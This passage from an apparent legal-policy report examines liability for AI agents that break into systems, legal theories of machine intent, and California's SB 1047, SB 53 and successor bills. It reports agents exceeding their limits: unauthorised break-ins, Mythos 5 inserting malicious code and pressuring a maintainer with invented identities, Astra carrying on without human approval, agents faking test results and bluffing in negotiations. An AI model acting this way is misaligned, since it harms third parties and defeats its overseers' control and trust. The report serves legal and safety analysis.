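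The officials who would bring a case have shown little interest in going that far. Kash Patel, the FBI director, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". This trigger is almost purely intent-based. It would cover a gang that trains a model to steal passwords, but none of the companies in the 2026 incidents. Patel argued that it would be wrong to punish someone who lawfully creates a model that a criminal then changes and passes on. That is a fair objection to punishing developers for misuse, but no criminal had interfered with the models that attacked Hugging Face.

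Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, also focuses on deliberate wrongdoers. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said more broadly that his department will investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of such a company.

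### How often agents do this unasked

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told CyberScoop that only the first company could defend itself by saying it hadn't known its agents might do this, and that nobody can after a second, third or fourth incident. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Not all of them involved hacking, but they make it harder for any developer to claim surprise.

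Whether repetition creates knowledge in the legal sense depends partly on how often agents behave like this. The best figures come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. In July it asked seven models to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag, and ran the test 122 times. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but didn't explain what they could do on the internet.

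AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Broken down by model, its figures are:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

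The rate for Mythos 5, about 21% of runs, is less reliable than it looks. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the nine runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to go out of bounds to succeed. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

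In September, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra in which both the task and everything outside it were simulated, so no real person could be a victim. It found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra sometimes asked for permission, then carried on without human approval.

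OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite, since Astra had left the tempting targets alone. A developer that relied on only one of these tests would have a poor idea of the risk. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

These rates give Kajunju's argument some mathematical support. If each run has a probability p of producing an attack, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one attack in n runs is:

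1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.292, a single run will probably not include an attack, but the chance of at least one attack in ten runs is about 97%. Ordinary customers use Astra with more safeguards. In a different test, OpenAI found that the settings it uses for customers could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Dividing 0.292 by 100 gives a chance of about 0.3% per run, which still makes at least one attack about 95% likely over a thousand runs, and a large developer may run many thousands.

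Courts would probably not find that a developer that had seen these figures knew its agents would commit a crime somewhere, even though the Model Penal Code treats awareness of a practical certainty as knowledge. A builder who puts up hundreds of towers can be almost sure that a worker will eventually die on one, but the law doesn't ordinarily treat him as having knowingly killed that worker. The figures are better evidence of recklessness, because they show a substantial risk that the developer was aware of. Whether the risk was also unjustifiable would depend on how useful the test was and how well the developer had contained it.

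### What existing law does reach

The CFAA still applies to anyone who directs an agent to break into a computer, because that person intends the entry. It should also be much easier to charge an employee who learns that an agent is inside another company's system and deliberately lets it continue.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA. The Mondaq note treats this as a possible route to compensation, but a victim would have to prove a violation of the statute, and so would face the same difficulty over intent as a prosecutor. CyberScoop's sources mention regulators as another route. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, without having to prove that anyone at the company meant to hack.

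A victim has a better chance under negligence law, because it depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. Calo thinks that OpenAI could benefit from the lack of precedent, but that later defendants will find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable. Weil's doubts about proving what counts as reasonable care would still apply, though the reports on the July incident should help because they describe the warnings and the containment in unusual detail.

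Hugging Face said on 31 July that it was not taking legal action at that time. By late September the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation. OpenAI was already facing the suit under California's computer-access law, and it calls the suit meritless.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, although he isn't sure the models are quite that dangerous. This is an argument from negligence, because the owner is at fault for not locking the cage. The traditional rule for tigers is stricter. The keeper of a wild animal generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was securely locked. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says some people want the same strict liability for companies whose agents break out. OpenAI would then have to pay for Hugging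 Face's losses however carefully it had designed the test.

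## Whether an AI system's own goals can count as intent

A tiger's keeper must pay for the injuries the tiger causes, whatever it was trying to do. But most serious crimes require that somebody intended or knew something, and in the 2026 break-ins only the agents could have met that requirement. If the law could treat an agent's own goals as intent, an intent-based trigger might cover such cases.

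There are three separate questions: whether an agent has goals, in the sense that they explain and predict its behaviour; whether the law may treat those goals as intent; and who would be liable if it did. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. For example, a wolf clearly has goals, but no modern court treats them as intent. Courts do convict companies of crimes that require intent, even though a company has no mind.

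### Signs of a goal

People predict a chess program's moves most easily by assuming that it is trying to win, even if they think it has no experiences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance". In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that people increasingly need this stance to make sense of AI agents. They ran two experiments to look for the signs that courts use to infer a person's purpose.

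In one experiment, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system in a test environment designed to obstruct it with missing components, blocked files and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to an easier task, and it hardly ever repeated a command that had failed. It succeeded more often when every kind of fault was active at once than when the faults were mild, because it abandoned small repairs and tried something quite different, such as another programming language. A jury would infer intent from similar behaviour in a person, such as trying a building's front door, then a window and then the skylight.

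The evidence is weaker than it appears. An agent that dropped its goal in 5% of such trials would still complete 50 without a change about one time in thirteen. Gervais and Nay also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human steering. The goal tested was also the one given in the agent's instructions. The importer's agent pursued its instructions too, but the legal difficulty is whether it also intended the break-in.

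The other experiment comes closer to that difficulty. Two agents with opposed aims negotiated a software licence 100 times and reached agreement every time. Nobody had told them to bluff, but they invented budget limits and costs to move the price. The dubious means came from the agents, as in the importer's case. But language models learn from text full of haggling buyers, so an agent might claim an imaginary budget limit out of habit, much as people say "fine" when a colleague asks how they are. To distinguish habit from purpose, one has to find out what the bluff was for.

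### Would the agent have done it anyway?

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a way to do this in a 2018 paper on formal definitions of blameworthiness and intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if bringing it about was a reason for its action. To check, suppose that the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did. If the agent could then have done at least as well by acting differently, the outcome was a reason for what it did. In simplified form, an agent that chose action a intended outcome O if:

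V(a) ≤ max V(a′, given O)

Here V(a) is the value the agent expected from its action. The right-hand side is the most it could have expected from any alternative action a′ if O had been certain anyway.

Suppose the importer's agent assigns 10 points to a complete table and 6 to a table with one supplier missing. It subtracts 1 point for having to find and enter the password. Using the password therefore scores 9 and leaving the gap scores 6, so the agent uses the password. A clerk at the supplier shares the account, and the login locks her out for a morning. The agent assigns no value, positive or negative, to the lockout.

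| Outcome assumed certain | Value of using the password | Value of leaving it alone | Did the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table is complete | 9 | 10 | Yes, as its end |
| The agent has access to the account | 9 | 10 | Yes, as a means |
| The clerk is locked out | 9 | 6 | No, this was a side effect |

Gaining access to the account was a reason for the agent to use the password, because if it already had access, it could have copied the figures without the password. Locking the clerk out was not a reason, because the agent would still have used the password if she were going to lose her morning anyway.

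An agent can also have two reasons for an action. Suppose the same login would let the agent finish another job worth 5 points. If only the table were guaranteed to be completed anyway, the agent would still log in for the other job, so under the simple test it would wrongly count as not intending to complete the table. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test outcomes in groups. If both jobs were guaranteed, logging in would be worth 14 points and doing nothing 15, so the agent wouldn't log in, which means it intended to complete both.

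The test leaves out the agent's lack of permission, which matters a great deal in law. The agent would have logged in just the same with the supplier's permission, so the lack of it wasn't a reason for logging in. The same is true of a burglar, who would take the silver just as readily if the owner invited him to. Under the Model Penal Code, even an offence that requires purpose usually requires only awareness of surrounding circumstances, such as a lack of permission. A court would therefore also need evidence of what information the agent had about permission, such as a notice on the login page that only the supplier's staff may enter.

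The law is also harsher about side effects. Someone who blows up an aeroplane to collect the insurance on its cargo may not want the passengers to die, but he knows that they will, and for most purposes the law treats that as intent. Hal Ashton, in a paper on definitions of intent suitable for algorithms, therefore separately defines "oblique" intent, which covers side effects that an algorithm foresees as almost certain. If the agent's log contained a prediction that the clerk would lose access, the lockout might count as obliquely intended.

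Ashton also has a practical reason for wanting definitions. American law bans traders from placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it, but cancelling an order is otherwise normal. A developer who wants a trading agent to obey this ban has to give it some definition of what it would mean for an agent to intend to cancel.

Nobody can read a list of points like the one above out of a real language model. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a 2024 paper by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, adapted the approach so that an evaluator can infer intentions from behaviour. The evaluator changes the situation so that the outcome is already certain, and watches whether the agent still acts. For the importer's agent, an evaluator could run the task 100 times unchanged and 100 times with the supplier's figures already in a file. If the agent used the password in 80 of the first hundred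 runs and 2 of the second, it was almost certainly using the password to get the figures. An evaluator could check the negotiating agents' bluffs in the same way, by fixing the price in advance and seeing whether the agents stopped claiming imaginary budget limits.

Investigators can put an AI agent through the same situation again, which they cannot do with a human burglar. However, reruns show what an agent tends to do, while a criminal charge concerns what happened on one occasion. The agent might also recognise the rerun as a test, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model before anyone tries one.

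OpenAI and METR disagree about whether the agents in the Hugging Face attack wanted solutions or information about the scorer. On either account, the agents broke in to get something, so they intended the break-in as a means, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense. This doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

### A score for intentional behaviour

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure a whole system instead of a single act. Their Functional Intentionality Test has five dimensions, and evaluators would score each from 0 to 4:

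- purpose, which is behaviour directed at a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, which means starting actions that no prompt requested
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence, meaning that the steps fit the goal and the explanations fit the steps

The average of the five scores places the system on one of five levels. Level 3, for example, begins at an average of 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari propose that people supervise systems more closely at higher levels and that developers keep most systems at lower levels, for instance by limiting their memory or how far ahead they plan.

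Chiappetta and Mahari present the test as a proposal that still needs validation, and there are no experimental results yet. The only score in their paper is an estimate of about 3.0 for a hypothetical agent that drafts contracts for a lawyer. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that the lawyer should approve key clauses before the agent changes them.

The equal weighting looks doubtful for legal purposes. An agent that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on every other dimension would average 3.2 and reach level 3, although it anticipated nothing. Under most criminal statutes, whether a defendant anticipated the result matters far more than whether his explanations were coherent. The score also can't distinguish an agent that asks before using someone else's password from an equally capable one that uses it without asking.

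A rule based on this score would use autonomy as its trigger. A regulator could usefully apply it before any harm occurred, but a high score would not establish that the agent had intended anything in particular. The reruns described above instead measure an agent's *propensity*, or how often it does what it is able to do. A legislature that wanted to regulate machine intent before harm occurred would probably have to regulate propensities.

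### Holding agents to an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would deny that an agent had intentions in the way people do, even if the evidence showed that it took a password in order to finish its task. They worry that an employer could escape liability by replacing a clerk, who can have a guilty mind, with a program that can't. They propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people who design, maintain and use the program would have to meet a standard of reasonable care where an offence or civil wrong would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a person.

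Ayres and Balkin base their main argument on why the law ever looks for an actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening his messages were, because people unsure which statements were illegal might otherwise avoid lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened out of speaking, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply the same rule to it.

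Ayres and Balkin would place the liability on people, who, unlike programs, can be frightened by it. An engineer who could go to prison for missing a risk that a reasonable engineer would have noticed has good reason to avoid lawful work that might go wrong. Ayres and Balkin's own examples come from defamation and copyright, where the usual penalty is money. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes by a real person, they would compare the chatbot to a badly designed product and examine whether its makers took reasonable care over training text, filters and testing. That is a sensible way to decide who pays damages, but a much weaker argument for convicting someone of a crime.

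O'Keefe and colleagues have more confidence in the agents. They argue that because current systems can already read and reason about laws, the law should impose duties on agents directly. An agent would become what they call a "legal actor", which has duties and whose actions legally count as its own, but which needn't have rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the case of babies, who have rights but almost no duties. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that people should blame the stabber and not the knife, but they think that if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

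Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break the law, at least in high-stakes settings. The importer's agent would have left a gap in the table and explained why. O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about government, because officials are often immune from lawsuits and an agency staffed by obedient software might carry out orders that human employees would refuse. They admit that slavery also imposed duties without rights, and they reject it as a model. They also wonder whether society could keep withholding rights from agents that had become economically important.

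Many legal duties involve a mental state, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer one or do without it. Under one of their proposals, an agent would commit an adapted version of an offence if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. They mark the adapted offence with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*", to distinguish it from the human crime. This standard is objective, like Ayres and Balkin's, but it applies to the agent's conduct rather than to the care taken by the people behind it.

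Gervais and Nay think that people who deny machine intent and people who want to make agents legal persons both misunderstand what intent does in law. They separate an agent's *status*, such as whether it is a legal person, from *attribution*, the decision to treat conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Contract law can attribute intent with little regard to what a person was actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced it because his words and conduct had reasonably appeared serious.

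They list five factors in favour of treating an agent's conduct as intentional:

- it chose means or strategies without human control
- it kept pursuing a goal through obstacles
- its design led people to rely on it
- nobody can explain how it reached its decision
- someone used it in a risky field or with vulnerable people

The first two are evidence about the agent's behaviour, while the others are mainly reasons for making somebody pay. An agent's decision is hardly more likely to have had a purpose because no one can explain it, although the lack of an explanation may be a good reason not to let the agent's owner benefit. A civil court could reach the same result openly through negligence or strict liability, without using the word "intent". Gervais and Nay partly anticipate this, because they want the answer to vary between areas of law and would not attribute criminal intent to the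 AI system.

### Reading an agent's reasons

Courts can't observe a person's thoughts, so they infer them from what the person did, said and knew. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using similar evidence for AI agents. A court might treat an agent as knowing any information someone entered for the task, much as it treats a company as knowing what is in its records. The agent's written reasoning could serve as evidence, as a person's notes do. Researchers in *interpretability*, who study how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, may one day be able to show whether the model had represented a consequence in advance.

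The written reasoning is the best of these for now, and it revealed a lot about the summer's attacks, but it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that an agent was blameless because its reasoning contains no guilty thoughts. An entry such as "this server belongs to someone else, but I need the file" is strong evidence of awareness, but finding no such entry is only weak evidence of innocence.

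Using this evidence in court might also make it less useful. A company that expected prosecutors to read its agents' reasoning would have a motive to delete that reasoning sooner or to train the agents to write it more blandly. A legislature could require companies to keep the records, but preventing the training would be harder. The reruns that Ward and colleagues' approach allows would be less affected, because they depend on what an agent does.

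### The comparison with companies

The law already attributes intent to companies, which is the usual reply to the claim that intent requires a mind. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* in 1909, American courts have convicted companies based on what their employees did and intended at work. English law has traditionally been narrower, and for many offences has counted only the state of mind of the senior people who control the company. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would go further than either and let a jury treat the company as a single actor, inferring its state of mind from all the circumstances. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a similar approach could work for AI agents.

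This shows that a legislature may attribute intent to something mindless if it has a good reason. But in all the traditional cases, people inside the company knew or wanted something, and the law transferred their intent to the company. With the importer's agent, the law would have to transfer a goal from software to people who never shared it. A company also has money to pay a fine, and directors who can change how it behaves.

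*Operational Agency* takes a more limited view, treating an agent's pursuit of goals only as a proxy for intent that helps a court trace human fault. This works well when the agent's goal matches its instructions, as when a trader orders an agent to break into a rival's server, though a prosecutor would then have the instructions too. It is less reliable when nobody chose the goal. For example, OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded a model for getting around its limits, and the resulting habit is weak evidence of what any engineer wanted.

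The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer's apparent intentions derive from those of its makers. Gervais and Nay answer that law has never required intent to be "original", since a company's intent is also derived from others. That is true, but it doesn't cover a goal the makers never had. Such a goal is better evidence of a fault in training or testing, which is a matter of negligence.

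An agent's behaviour may also be evidence of recklessness, Gervais and Nay argue, if the developer already knew of such behaviour from tests. They add that courts can treat *willful blindness*, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one strongly suspects, as knowledge. This would weaken the incentive not to test, which Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about, but a developer who didn't test and never suspected anything would not be willfully blind. So an agent's goals can help establish what a person knew, even if the law never treats them as the agent's own intent.

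### Agents that hire people

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers agents that recruit human helpers. An agent with a payment card can already hire people through freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. In Krook's first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up a pyramid scheme. It hires people to set up a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings, and some of them may not know they are helping with a crime.

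Under criminal law's *innocent agent* doctrine, whoever directs a crime is responsible for what an unwitting helper does. In an old English case, a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, as if he had given the child the apple himself. In the pyramid scheme, the doctrine would place responsibility for an unwitting helper's acts on software, which no court can convict.

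Krook examines five scenarios, with four possible defendants in each: the user, the agent, the developer and the hired helper. Only one of the 20 outcomes is clear liability, for a user who deliberately orders a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew or intended or whether they were negligent, and in nine he finds none. These figures somewhat exaggerate the liability gap, because the agent accounts for five of the nine. The scenarios are also not equally likely, and deliberate misuse may well be the most common. Krook excuses the developer in the pyramid-scheme scenario because it did not foresee the agent's behaviour. That assumption was easier to make before the summer of 2026.

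The case of Jaswant Singh Chail shows why causing a crime and intending it need separate treatment. Chail told a chatbot companion that he meant to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. It replied, "That's very wise," and the judge later found that its encouragement had contributed to his attempt. Krook thinks that a human who had written such messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must intend to encourage the crime. A companion built to be agreeable might well have praised almost any plan, in which case the assassination was not part of the reason for its reply. Its makers could still be at fault for building a chatbot that would encourage such a plan.

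Krook rejects making agents themselves criminally liable. If the penalty applied to a single running copy, the user could open a new chat, and if it applied to the whole model, it would fall on millions of copies that had done nothing wrong. He describes O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal as a lesser form of personhood, although they say it doesn't require personhood. His objection doesn't defeat their proposal, because they rely on developers to design lawful agents rather than on the threat of punishing the agents.

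### Blaming the agent

Talking about an agent's intent might help a company by drawing attention away from its managers. Nguyen and colleagues made this complaint about the word "rogue" after the Hugging Face attack. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that calling agents actors more accurately describes what developers do, which is to create and direct a new kind of actor. They say this description also supports a duty to make agents follow the law. Gervais and Nay warn that if an agent's behaviour is treated as having no legal significance, everyone involved can use its autonomy as an excuse.

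Whether the company escapes liability depends on how a statute treats the agent's intent. If the agent's intent counts against the developer, as an employee's would, the developer can't use it to avoid liability. A rule that made the agent the defendant would protect the developer very well, since the agent owns nothing and can't go to prison. There is also a risk that jurors who hear about an agent's goals for several days will start to think of its developer as a bystander. A judge could reduce that risk by telling them plainly whose liability they are deciding.

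### Laws that avoid the question

Legislators can write rules that don't depend on an AI system's mind. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The European Commission's 2021 draft had covered only techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. Under the final text, a regulator can act on the effect alone, and a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction confirms that the provider need not have intended the harm. The ban could therefore cover the agent that learned to keep subscribers by making them feel guilty, if its messages impaired their judgement and the harm was serious enough.

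Intent remains part of one ban, though, which covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The article doesn't specify whether the purpose must be a person's. A company could argue that an agent that came to use guilt as a sales method by chance had no purpose in the relevant sense. The neighbouring ban, on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, doesn't include the word "purposefully".

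As Ayres and Balkin describe it, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a US bill of December 2023, would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind for certain breaches of securities law and made people strictly liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

California's legislature has defined some AI harms by whether the model's conduct would be a crime if a human did the same thing. SB 1047 would have counted certain disasters as "critical harm" if a model caused them while acting with limited human oversight and its conduct would have been a sufficiently serious crime "if committed by a human". SB 53, which became law in 2025, has a similar clause in its definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault,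 extortion or theft if a human had done it. Both clauses describe harms that developers must try to prevent, and neither makes the model itself guilty of anything.

O'Keefe and colleagues found the same device in bills from New York and Illinois, and a stronger version in Rhode Island. The Rhode Island bill would have made developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties when the model acted in a way that, for "an adult human of sound mind", would have been negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime. Because negligence would be enough, an injured person would often not need to address intent.

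The crimes in California's clauses are harder to apply because they have their own mental elements. Theft, for example, generally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property, so whoever applies the clause must imagine a human thief and decide what that person believed. When Mythos 5 published its malicious package, its reasoning had concluded that it was in a simulation. A person who sincerely believed that would not have intended to harm real computers, but a person who knew the facts would have. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem for hacking by listing cyberattacks separately, without the comparison to a human. The problem would still arise if an agent emptied a real bank account after concluding that it was a test account.

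## California's SB 1047, its veto and the frontier-model bills that followed

California has SB 53 because a stricter bill, SB 1047, failed the year before. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Legislators in other states and in Congress have since reused parts of it, usually in a milder form.

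### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost.

Fine-tuned models had lower thresholds. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the duties. Fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million but used less computation produced a "derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. At the earlier example's rate of $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million, so the original developer would have kept some responsibility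 for other people's fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $42 million.

Under a literal reading of the bill, a fine-tune that cost less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. That was a large concession to people who publish open models, because most fine-tuning costs far less. It also left a gap, because removing a model's refusals costs little. The bill partly filled the gap by requiring the original developer to consider how others might modify the model when testing it.

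From 2027, a state agency would have updated both computing thresholds every year. It couldn't have changed the $100 million and $10 million minimums, which would have risen only with inflation.

### Critical harms and the duty to prevent them

The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included the same level of harm from a model's conduct that would have been a serious crime if committed by a human, and other similarly serious harms. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, much as a16z wants policy to consider only the risk that AI adds.

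Before it started training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification
- be able to shut down the model promptly, along with every copy and derivative it controlled
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version and put senior staff in charge of following it
- take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm

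After training, the bill would have required the developer to meet further conditions before releasing the model or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have prohibited the release or use. It also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

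SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that rented out large computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computation to train a covered model, the company would have had to find out who the customer was and whether they intended to train one. This was an unusual use of intent, since training a model was lawful.

SB 1047 therefore used a proxy for capability to decide who had duties, and an objective standard to decide whether they had met them. The Attorney General wouldn't have had to prove that a developer intended harm, but could have sought the main civil penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For the $139 million training run in the earlier example, the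 maximums would have been $13.9 million and $41.7 million. Neither amount would deter a large laboratory much, although the Attorney General could also have sought damages and a court order.

### The dispute over the bill

ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. If he was right, the bill would have required little new work from the companies but made their promises enforceable in court. OpenAI's later revisions of its own framework suggest that enforceability matters.

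Bengio supported the bill because he thought society had to act before a dangerous model became public. Anthropic asked for amendments and got some of them. In August 2024 it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that California's would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state.

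Open-source developers complained that nobody can shut down a model that strangers have downloaded. The final text addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. It did less to address the fear, shared by Howard and Ng, that companies would stop publishing weights. A developer that published a model still had to take reasonable care that it wouldn't enable a catastrophe, and couldn't recall the weights if it made a mistake.

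The phrase "reasonable care" was a problem. Negligence law has long used it, but no court had applied it to training a frontier model. The bill told courts to consider, among other things, whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of rivals with comparably powerful models. A developer that did what its rivals did would have been fairly safe from liability. That might have pushed the most careless company to improve, but it gave the others little reason to do more.

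### Two objections that pull apart

In his veto message, the Governor of California objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. In his view, it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

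On the first objection the bill covered too little, and on the second it covered too much. A law can have both faults, but the obvious remedy for each makes the other worse. Four invented cases show why:

| Model and use | SB 1047 | A rule for high-risk settings | A rule based on tests for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $200 million general model suggests recipes | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the model has such abilities |
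| The same model helps to run a power station | Covered | Covered | Covered if the model has such abilities |
| A $2 million model designs toxins for a hobbyist | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A $2 million model sorts hospital records | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

Lowering the cost threshold to $1 million would address Newsom's first objection by covering the toxin model. But it would also cover thousands of models that suggest recipes and sort records, which would run against his second objection. Limiting the law to high-risk settings, such as hospitals and power stations, would exempt the recipe models, but it would also exempt the toxin model, which a hobbyist could use at home.

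Newsom could reply that both objections make the same complaint, that money and computation aren't the same as risk. His veto message raises the possibility of evaluating a system's "actual risks" instead, and a rule like the one in the last column might satisfy him. But nobody knows whether a model is dangerous until someone tests it. A law that covered small dangerous models would therefore have to require tests, or at least some screening, from many small developers that SB 1047 left alone, which would burden innovation more than the bill he vetoed.

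SB 1047 imposed duties on the developer once for each model, plus annual reviews. A café owner who used the model to write a menu had no duties, so the complaint about basic functions misdescribes how the bill worked. The developer of a harmless large model did have to pay for tests and an audit, but the cost didn't grow with the number of harmless uses.

Newsom's argument about small models was stronger. The state agency could have lowered the bill's computing threshold, but the fixed dollar minimum would still have excluded a model that cost $2 million. The results of o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, also supported his argument. But a law on the largest models doesn't stop a legislature from passing another one on toxin design. Wiener responded that the veto left the companies building the most powerful systems with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

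Newsom's veto left room for regulating development, which Perault thought the law should leave alone. Newsom wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be justified, but he wanted a law with better evidence behind it. In June 2025, a group of academics he had asked for advice recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based SB 53 largely on those ideas, and Newsom signed it that September.

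### The successors

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in spring 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. Utah's HB 286, which combined safety plans with child-protection plans, failed in March 2026 after the White House opposed it. Illinois took up the subject in SB 315. Two bills followed in the U.S. House in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). For these two bills, the table uses the texts their sponsors published that month.

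| Measure | Trigger | Covered party | Main duties | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Its developer, with most duties for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Mainly developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a framework; register with the state; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
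| Utah HB 286 | Training compute | Large frontier developers | Publish plans for public safety and child protection; protect whistleblowers | Civil penalties | Failed |
| FRONTIER Act | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Its developer, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Report on models and incidents; larger firms also need a framework and outside checks; obey emergency orders | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order; prison for wilful breach | Pending; lapses in January 2027 |
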